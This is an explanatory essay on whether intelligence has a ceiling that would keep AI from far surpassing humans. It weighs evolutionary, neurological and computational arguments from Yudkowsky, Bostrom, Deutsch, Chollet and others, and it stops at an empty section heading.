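# Is intelligence subject to special limits that would keep AI from far exceeding humans?

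## What it would mean for intelligence to be limited

Artificial intelligence (AI) already outperforms people at many tasks, and several companies are trying to build systems that would do so at nearly all of them. Some researchers expect machines to surpass human thinking by as much as engines surpass human muscle. Others expect progress to stop sooner because of the laws of physics, the theorems of logic, the growing resources needed for each further improvement, or a world too unpredictable for more intelligence to help much. People who work on AI safety need to know how capable the systems they are preparing for could become.

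The dispute usually starts from an analogy with the human body. AISafety.info's introductory article *Human level is not the limit* points out that skyscrapers are much larger than people, bulldozers much stronger, aircraft much faster and bridges much sturdier, and infers that machines can probably outdo people at general problem-solving too. The analogy doesn't prove this by itself, since thinking might differ from physical abilities in some way that matters, but it does put the burden on anyone who thinks minds are an exception to explain why.

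For intelligence to be a special case, it must have a ceiling, a level of ability that no system can pass, whatever the reason. The headroom, meaning the distance between human ability and that ceiling, must also be small. Speed meets only the first condition. Nothing travels faster than light, which moves at about 300 million metres a second, but a sprinter reaches about 12 and an airliner about 250, so the limit doesn't keep machines from being much faster than runners. Noughts and crosses meets both conditions, because an attentive ten-year-old plays it perfectly and the best computer can only draw against her. Anyone who thinks intelligence is special has to argue that cognitive work in general is more like noughts and crosses than like running.

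### The terms of the dispute

Intelligence, for this purpose, is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. The idea has a mathematical version. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, take their bearings from a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Imagine every task that a computer could in principle simulate, each with a reward for doing well. The score of an agent π is

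Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum covers all such tasks μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more. The score has a maximum, which a theoretical agent called AIXI attains by definition. No computer can run AIXI, so every machine that anyone builds will fall short of it. On this definition, then, intelligence certainly has a ceiling. The formula gives no hint of how far below it human beings stand.

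Not everyone agrees that intelligence should be measured by ability. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the field has no settled conception of intelligence, and cites François Chollet's rival proposal that intelligence is efficiency at learning new abilities. This means capability per unit of input, where the inputs include data, computing power and built-in knowledge. On Chollet's view, a system that improves only because its makers gave it ten times the hardware has not become more intelligent. This definition seems less useful for questions of safety, because a machine can outwit people even if it needs a warehouse full of chips to do so.

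Human level means roughly what a typical adult can do on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at about that level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, sets a higher threshold of at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This difference is easy to miss in an argument, because "slightly above human level" could mean slightly above an average office worker or slightly above a very good physicist.

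Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the strongest human players at the board game Go, is not superintelligent because it can do nothing else. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard is so far above human level that a limit on intelligence could allow AI to surpass humans but still prevent superintelligence.

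A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and researchers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers whether a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be feasible in 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, or four orders of magnitude more, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

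Counting only FLOP understates progress, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. By 2019, researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computation. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year, based on annual increases of 1.5-fold in hardware performance, 2.5-fold in spending and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 11.25.

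In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) uses the same phrase more narrowly, for the amount of AI research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. Neither quantity measures intelligence. Running the same artificial researcher on fewer chips makes room for more researchers, but it doesn't make them smarter.

### Six ceilings and a speed limit

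Ord's paper is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does better research, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this could end in an "intelligence explosion". Ord asks, among other things, where such a process would level off, and lists six kinds of ceiling. Several could exist at once at different heights, and progress would stop at the lowest one that nobody finds a way around.

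The highest limits are those of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn what it could not deduce. It would lose some games in which its opponent started with a large enough advantage, and it might face systems too chaotic to predict. The next highest limits are on intelligence per unit of resource. Even perfect hardware running perfect algorithms needs matter and energy, and the Sun is only one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy. A mind that drew on the whole galaxy might be smarter than one that drew only on the Sun, but it would take a very long time to create because expansion between the stars is slow.

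Two more ceilings apply only to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other method could do with the same computing power. Much public scepticism is about one kind of neural network. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that scaling up large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, won't be nearly enough to produce superintelligence. Newport adds that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible. But the argument about scaling, if correct, leaves open how far a different method might go.

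Training data may also limit how capable AI becomes. Ord observes that the available data leave out much of what people know but do not put into words. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say how they can tell, and no transcript from the ward will contain that skill. Genewein and colleagues discuss a more radical possibility, the "abstraction barrier": systems that learn mainly from human concepts might be unable to form new ones. If so, a single system could stall at about human level, although they allow that large groups of systems might still go well beyond it.

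The last of the six is an earlier stall, caused by some defect in the AI that begins the process. A case Ord describes elsewhere in the paper fits well. Suppose an agent keeps redesigning its scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions) without changing the model. The agent might find some improvements, but it would probably run out of them quickly.

Only the highest of these ceilings limits intelligence as such. The others limit what can be done with a particular energy supply, type of chip or algorithm, body of data or starting point, and engineers can replace most of those. So a prediction that AI will level off means little unless we know which ceiling it refers to. The lower ceilings still matter. If neural networks stalled next year and nobody found anything better until 2060, the highest ceiling would make no practical difference to anyone making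 plans now.

Ord treats limits on the speed of improvement separately from all six. He considers the most likely cause of such a limit to be a minimum "generation time", the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Some improvements, such as redesigning a scaffold, take seconds. Developing a better method of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, takes months, and developing a successor to the ultraviolet lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times, but probably not to zero. A minimum generation time would stop progress from accelerating for ever, but it wouldn't change the height of any ceiling on intelligence. Progress below the speed limit could still feel fast. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring what used to be a decade's worth of progress.

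### Four questions that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from answering one of the following questions and supposing that the answer settles another.

- Does a ceiling exist?
- How high is it?
- How fast will AI approach it?
- How much power does ability below it give?

The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* goes through several limits from physics and the theory of computation, and concludes that self-improvement would be laborious, though still much faster than human research. One reader replied that the post had shown that limits exist but offered no strong argument about how far or how fast AI could go. This seems right. For instance, we could know how much computation can fit into a cubic metre without knowing how long a machine will take to get near that limit.

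Few people dispute that intelligence has a ceiling. AISafety.info, which expects machines to hugely outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion, also says they would not be infinitely intelligent or able to solve every problem. It is much harder to say how high the ceiling is. Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits ranging from the speed of light to the halting problem (no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop), but acknowledge that these do not easily show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. They think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least for groups of AI systems. A limit on individual minds need not limit groups in the same way, since ten thousand copies of a system no smarter than one person could together outdo any single person.

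How fast AI improves is a separate question from whether its intelligence has a limit. Tadepalli models whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and finds that it does in 49% of simulated cases. The model puts no upper limit on the level of technology, so its result is about the pace of progress and can't show where progress would end. AI could improve quickly and still reach a low ceiling within a year.

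A system can be extremely capable and still gain little power if its task depends on permission, money, slow experiments or luck. People on opposite sides of the debate accept this, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into gains in power.

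In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) identifies three predictions made by people who expect superintelligence soon: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams points out that each prediction combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. A reader can therefore accept all three directions but reject the predicted speed and scale.

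### Three views, and why planners care

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that intelligence has limits and bottlenecks, but they see no reason for one to fall close to the human range, since brains have limitations that machines do not share. A contrary view is that the human brain is already a universal learner and is closer to the best a physical mind can be than most forecasts of superintelligence assume. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the main constraint is outside the machine, because how fast AI transforms society will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

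These views lead to different plans for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and keeping them correctable. People can now often judge an AI system's work by examining it, and if the ceiling is low, experts may always be able to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that capabilities will not stop at the level of the most capable humans, and concludes that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the cognitive work in safety research, with humans checking the results as best they can. If progress stalled before AI could cause severe harm, much of that preparation would turn out to be unnecessary, because the danger it was meant for would not have arisen. Wrongly counting on a ceiling is a worse mistake, because a developer could end up in charge of systems whose work nobody on its staff could check.

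The speed of AI progress also affects the plans, however high the limit on intelligence is. Ord warns that if capability jumped sharply from one release to the next, society would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect institutions to set the pace, treat alignment as only one of many defences and would put society's resilience to AI at the centre.

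## The case that human level is nowhere near the limit

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to think the limit on intelligence is anywhere near human level. They argue partly from how people came to be as intelligent as they are, and partly from what computers can do that brains cannot. Their case requires that machines can do the kind of work that brains do, but it doesn't depend on any forecast of how soon AI will improve. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they point out that brains consist of parts that people can study, and that a machine could do the same work by other means. For example, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, found its moves in a very different way from him.

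### Why evolution would have stopped early

Humans are the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, and in evolutionary terms they began almost as soon as they were intelligent enough. Our ancestors' brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 86 billion over about 1.5 million years, according to the journalist Douglas Fox's *The Physical Limits to Genius* in Scientific American. Farming, writing and computers all came within the last 12,000 years or so, too short a time for natural selection to have added much intelligence. If civilisation had needed more intelligence than people have, they would have remained hunter-gatherers until they evolved it. So humans probably have little more than the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation.

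The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave this debate much of its vocabulary, thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". AISafety.info makes the same point, describing humans as just the first generally intelligent system that worked.

This argument places humans, the first species able to start a civilisation, near the minimum intelligence needed to do so, but it doesn't establish how much higher the ceiling is. If the ceiling were only slightly above the minimum, humans would be close to it as well. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if the least intelligence that can start a civilisation were also nearly the most that any physical system can have.

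A sceptic might reply that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve brains, so it would have found anything much better. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) take this reply seriously in *The Wisdom of Nature*, which is about drugs and other ways to enhance people. For any proposed improvement, they ask why we have not already evolved to have it. They accept three kinds of answer, and each seems to apply to intelligence.

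Human brains evolved under an energy constraint that is looser for AI, because the owners of a data centre can buy more electricity. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For a hunter-gatherer who often went hungry, a slightly better brain could easily have used more energy than it was worth.

Another reason to think human intelligence is far from the limit is that natural selection favours surviving offspring, which is not the same as favouring intelligence. A talent for topology would have done little to help our ancestors survive or reproduce. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives the example of mental arithmetic. Science depends on it, but people are very bad at it compared with what is possible, because evolution did not shape brains for it.

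Engineers have tools and materials that evolution never had. Evolution could only modify existing animals. In humans, larger brains were harder to evolve because the birth canal can widen only so much before it interferes with walking upright. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this kind of argument, since evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot.

The growth of our ancestors' brains does not directly show how much intelligence comes from size, or establish that doubling the neurons produces a civilisation. In *New report*, which announces a paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky argues that brains grew because extra brain tissue had begun to bring greater benefits for survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring had improved.

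### What holds neurons back

A bigger brain does not reliably make an animal cleverer. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Part of the reason is that a bigger body gives the brain more routine work, such as controlling more muscle fibres. Another part is that, in most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain does, so they sit further apart and need longer axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others.

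Longer axons mean longer delays. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling its width doubles its energy use and makes the signals only about 40% faster. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about four times the width and energy. Communication already accounts for four-fifths of the human cortex's energy use.

Thicker axons also take up space. The two halves of the brain exchange signals through the corpus callosum, a large bundle of axons. If this bundle grew enough in a bigger brain to keep the halves as well connected as before, with no extra delay, it would push them so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

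Primates partly avoid these problems because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms. But small neurons still use energy. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their calories, and may have to forage for eight hours a day. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that human brains can use 20% only because our ancestors learned to cook, which makes many more calories available from food.

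Neurons could sit closer together and communicate faster if they were even smaller, but noise prevents this. A neuron signals by opening ion channels, proteins that act as valves in its membrane, and ordinary heat can also open or close a channel at random. The signal is reliable only when many channels act together, and a thinner axon has fewer of them.

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. At that size, a single ion channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would be less noisy, but opening and closing them would take more energy.

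These limits apply to brains made of neurons, and chips have no ion channels. Transistors do face a version of the same trade-off, since a single atom in the wrong place can make a small enough transistor unpredictable. But engineers can change the material or start again with a new design, while evolution has to work with existing parts. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of Fox's article, the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares evolution to someone building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Engineers can also add more hardware. MIRI notes that giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes a matter of connecting ten times as many chips, which is easier than widening the birth canal to allow for larger brains.

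A machine can use far more energy than a human brain, which runs on a fifth of one person's diet. It could therefore do more computing even if brains are already about as energy-efficient as possible. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a critic's forum post, may be right that living cells are close to that limit.

Very different animals have ended up with similar brains, which is a more troubling piece of evidence. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. Such convergence usually means that evolution has little room left to improve a design. *Limits to Learning*, another forum post, adds that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and octopuses have reached much the same level of intelligence despite being only distantly related.

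If these animals all stopped there because neurons need so much energy, machines can go further. But if evolution has found the best way to process information, not just the best way to do it with neurons, machines might face the same limit. We can't tell from the convergence which is true. It seems relevant that one species with the usual arrangement, our own, went far beyond the rest, although *Limits to Learning* attributes much of this to human culture.

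### What computers have that brains lack

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers become more powerful.

- **Input and output.** Today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal speed.** More computing power lets an AI think faster, either by shortening each step or by doing more steps at once.
- **Memory.** An AI can keep far more in mind at a time than a person can, and present systems have already memorised large parts of the internet.
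- **Change of hardware.** An AI can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Copying.** Its operators can duplicate it along with everything it has learned, keep backups, and start or stop copies as they need them.
- **Sharing of experience.** One copy can replay what another has seen and done. If the copies are identical, they can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their networks.

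The last two probably matter most. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. An AI would need to learn surgery only once. On sharing experience, however, Genewein and colleagues warn that observing someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. If a surgeon changes plan because of something she felt with her fingers, a video will show the change but not the reason.

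Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages of digital machines. Analogue computation, which brains partly rely on, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and give out so little information. A machine without that limit may never need to summarise what it takes in, and so may not learn to think in abstractions as people do. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

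Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while by their figures even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. They suppose that reproducing the effect of one neural signal takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. A machine could then still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

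The calculation covers only passing on a signal, not deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation that decision takes, but they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in sequence, because biological computation tends to do many things at once. The figure also leaves out the time and energy that real computers spend moving data, and it assumes that someone has already worked out which computations to run. It is best read as a reason to think that human speed is not a natural limit, rather than as a forecast of how fast any particular machine will think.

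### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as chimpanzees cannot do algebra.

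*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates how working faster differs from adding people. Someone working at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one person. Groups do best at work that can be split into parts, and they lose time to communication.

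Once a machine reaches human level, faster hardware leads fairly directly to the speed form, and copying to the collective form. Copies should also become much cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if present trends in hardware and algorithms continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold drop each year, the cost would fall by a factor of about 4,000 in six years, from $1 billion to about $250,000.

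Genewein and colleagues are most confident that AI won't plateau near human level when many systems work as a collective. The gain depends on how well the copies work together, and ten thousand identical copies might all make the same mistake. But well-organised copies might achieve a great deal. A large group of fast, expert-level systems might even count as a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' standard without having any idea that a human couldn't have.

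The case for quality superintelligence is less direct. The evolutionary argument makes it likely that better minds than ours are possible, but we can't infer from it what they would do differently. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an earlier MIRI text, suggests that developers could build machines from the ground up to approximate ideal reasoning about probabilities, and that the machines could inspect and edit their own algorithms, which people can hardly do.

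Neither suggestion describes today's AI very well. The leading systems are neural networks that acquire their abilities through training, and nobody designs their reasoning step by step. MIRI itself now stresses that engineers cannot explain why a modern AI makes a given choice. An AI that tried to improve its own thinking by editing it would presumably have the same difficulty.

A larger working memory seems more likely than greater speed to improve thinking. Someone who could keep a whole legal code in mind might notice a contradiction between two distant clauses that a faster reader would miss every time. AI systems have also begun to solve mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve, though persistence and speed might explain some of those results.

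Bostrom thinks the three forms would eventually have much the same abilities, because each could be used to develop the others. For example, a million fast researchers of human ability might design a mind better than their own. That is plausible if such minds are possible, but it gives no reason to believe that they are. If the quality of intelligence had a limit just above human level, even a million researchers would find nothing much better to build.

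### What the differences between people show

Differences between people offer some evidence about quality. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a scale of intelligence that continues to the right. Human brains are physically almost the same, but people tend to see the gap between the village idiot and Einstein as enormous because they deal only with other people. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so brain size accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ability.

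Small differences between brains may produce large differences in achievement. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. If so, a few more small changes might produce a mind far beyond Einstein's.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why this may not follow. Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank. Mending it might take an afternoon, but you couldn't infer from that how hard it would be to design a faster rocket car.

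Human brains may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and selection takes time to remove them, so people would vary in intelligence even if the basic design were almost impossible to improve. On this view, Einstein may have had an unusually good copy of the ordinary human brain rather than a better kind of brain.

Grace's objection weakens the inference from human variation, but it doesn't suggest that Einstein was close to a ceiling. If harmful mutations explain much of the variation, a person with none of them might well be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above the average. Scott Alexander, who discusses the calculation on the blog Slate Star Codex, says it sounds absurd, and it does extrapolate far beyond any observed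 combination of genes. But even a small fraction of that improvement would produce people much cleverer than anyone alive.

Alexander also doubts that the range of human intelligence is as narrow as Yudkowsky's scale suggests. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The largest human brain differed from the smallest by nearly as much as the smallest differed from a large chimpanzee's. Brain volume is a crude measure of intelligence, as Alexander says, but a wide human range would help explain why chess programs took decades to improve from weak player to world champion.

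If the range of human intelligence is wide, AI might take a long time to pass from ordinary to exceptional human ability, but it would not have to stop there. Alexander points out that if evolution produced such a wide range so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as anyone who can build a hydrogen bomb can build a bigger one by adding hydrogen. He conceded that AI progress at the time did not fit this comparison, because each better chess engine took a lot of new work. Genewein and colleagues attribute more recent progress to training larger models on more data with more computing power, which fits the comparison better.

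## The case that intelligence has a limit not far above humans

Most people who doubt that AI will far surpass human thought point to cost, data or the slow pace of real-world processes. A smaller group thinks intelligence itself is limited. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds can already understand anything that any mind could, and the AI researcher François Chollet argues that people already learn almost as efficiently as anything could. Others hold that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, or that little remains for a greater intelligence to figure out. Some of these people are not arguing that intelligence has a limit near the human level.

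### Minds that can explain anything

Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, starts from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Almost every modern computer is universal, including the one in a washing machine. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he applies this idea to minds in four steps.

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
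2. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can carry out any computation that an artificial mind can.
3. Human and artificial hardware can therefore differ only in speed and memory.
4. Technology can remove those differences, because people can use the same hardware that makes the machines fast.

A mind also needs the right software, since a universal computer with no program understands nothing. Deutsch thinks people already have the software that matters, the ability to guess at explanations and criticise them. He calls people universal explainers. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack anything else, he says, Rees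 is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is close to believing in the supernatural.

That last step seems too quick, because quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees and yet isn't supernatural. Deutsch would say that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers. But it is hard to see how we could check this, since, as one reader in the discussion remarked, a human can't think of something that humans can't think of.

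The more usual reply is that universality concerns what a computer can do eventually, while engineers care about what it can do in a useful amount of time. A washing machine's chip with enough extra memory could run a weather forecast, but too slowly for the forecast to be useful. In Joseph Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker granted that a universal machine could do everything a person does, given arbitrary time and computing power, but added that nobody would try to play video games on a washing machine. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that if Deutsch's inference worked, all universal computers would be equally capable, which they plainly are not. Even the technology writer Kevin Kelly, a strong sceptic of superintelligence, says that all thinking is equivalent only "if you ignore time".

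In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch to explain what he means by a mind's range, and Deutsch volunteered that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a very large number of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe. His argument therefore depends heavily on its fourth step, that people will be able to match the machines' speed and memory. Patel doubted that this would be easy. If it takes 20 years to develop a way to connect brains to fast hardware, the machines will be ahead for 20 years, and a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than ours gets through a century of thinking in under four days.

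It is also unclear whether the person or the computer would be doing the thinking. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A person with a computer may well be cleverer than the person alone, but if the computer does nearly all the work, the pair are superhuman mainly because of the computer.

Patel's other objection was about differences between people. He said that more than a fifth of American adults have such poor literacy that they can't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented a quantum algorithm. Deutsch answered that, except where the brain is damaged, the difference is one of software, and that these adults could learn quantum computing if they first learned the culture it belongs to. He even guessed that an ape could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If he is right, the difference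 between an ape and a physicist is mostly software, and two universal computers can differ in practice as much as those two do. To rule out a similar difference between us and a machine, Deutsch needs the further claim that explaining is all or nothing, with no better way of doing it than the human one. He gives reasons to think that people can explain a great deal, but much less reason to think that nothing could be far better at finding explanations.

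Deutsch thinks that knowledge can grow without end and that people with the right equipment can keep up with anything, so he is not arguing for a low limit on intelligence. If he is right, human ability has no nearby limit either.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has a simpler way of thinking about limits in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, a transcript of an exchange with Patel. He observes that a fixed amount of computing, say 10^40 operations, can be used in only finitely many ways, so one of them must be best by whatever standard you choose. Write M(C) for the best score that any program can get with C operations. M(C) never falls as C increases, because a program doesn't have to use all its operations. If the brain does C operations, a person scores at most M(C) and might score far less. Nothing in the argument suggests that evolution found the best program, and even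 if it had, a machine with a thousand times as much computing would have a ceiling at least as high and probably higher.

Christiano thinks there is also a best way to act when computing is unlimited, but no physical machine could work it out, just as none could run AIXI. So his remark establishes that intelligence has a limit for any given amount of computing, but leaves open how far that limit is above human intelligence.

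### Clever people who don't take over the world

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet, who created the widely used neural network software Keras, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He was disputing the idea that engineers could make a brain in a jar smarter and smarter regardless of its situation. Children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read.

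Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would take over the world, which they don't. In his view, most of our intelligence lies in our civilisation, in books, mathematics, instruments and the work of billions of other people. He said that no individual can build an AI more capable than themselves, and he expected that no individual AI could build one more capable than itself.

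Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). On IQ, he first quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose whole response was "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" He then argues that none of these men had a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than normal. He adds that the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that no human could walk on the Moon.

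Yudkowsky is right that the range of human talent doesn't limit what other minds can do. Chollet's observation suggests that, among humans, greater talent brings rather little extra power, but the cause might be the world people act in rather than their brains.

On civilisation, Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Human players had built up their knowledge over many generations, and the best of them learned from masters and from records of old games. AlphaGo Zero started with none of this and was far better than any human after three days. So it can't be a general rule that a single system never gets much further than civilisation has. Yudkowsky says that if the rule holds for designing AI but fails for Go, someone needs to explain why.

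A program can play millions of games of Go against itself at little cost, and the rules decide who won, whereas a biologist who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to patients and wait. AlphaGo Zero therefore refutes the general rule but does not show that an AI could redo all of science by itself. An AI would not have to, because it can read what civilisation has written and use its laboratories, so Chollet's argument is weaker against it than against a machine that starts from nothing.

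Yudkowsky also doubts that civilisation is as good at thinking as its size suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people at chess, though they coordinated in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. It was only one game, but it illustrates how much people lose when they have to combine their thinking by talking. Copies of one AI system might lose less.

Chollet's essay allows for superhuman AI. He wrote that civilisation "may eventually lead to artificial brains with greater intelligence" than any one person's, but he denied that one such brain could then improve itself explosively without the rest of civilisation. His essay is mostly about how fast progress happens and who brings it about, so a reader could accept nearly all of it and still expect AI to eventually far exceed human intelligence.

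### An engine near its maximum efficiency

Chollet now argues that intelligence has a maximum and that people are close to it. He still defines intelligence as he did in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) describes his latest benchmark as a test of how efficiently a system learns in environments it has never seen. In a post that the blogger Alex Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is so round that any improvement is marginal.

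Chollet is surely right that such a ratio has a maximum, because no learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains. It is much harder to say whether people are near that maximum. Towell accepts that they are, and cites their scores of about 85% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to measure this kind of learning. These scores show that people are good at puzzles that a human designed for human solvers, but not how few examples an ideal learner would need.

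Even if people are close to the maximum, that would matter less than it seems to. Human muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into work, and a good diesel engine perhaps 40%. Engines are therefore less than twice as efficient as muscles, and physical limits keep them from getting much better. But a bulldozer is thousands of times more powerful than a labourer, because it burns more fuel. In the same way, a machine that learned no more from each book than a person does, but read a million times as many, could know and do far more than any person.

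Chollet answers that speed, memory and perfect recall are separate from intelligence, and that people can get most of their benefits from tools such as notebooks, databases and calculators. Towell calls this the weakest point in Chollet's argument. A notebook can store 500 facts, but a person can think about only a handful of them at once. If a pattern depends on how all 500 interact, someone who goes through them a few at a time may never see it. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another's positions. Biologists worked for decades on predicting the shapes of proteins, with supercomputers to help them, and the AI system AlphaFold then did it far better.

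On Chollet's definition, AlphaFold may not be intelligent at all, because it is a specialised program that learned from a very large number of known structures. That is a fair use of the word, but if intelligence means efficiency at learning, it is only one ingredient of what an AI can do, and a limit on it would not limit the rest.

### Smarter in which way?

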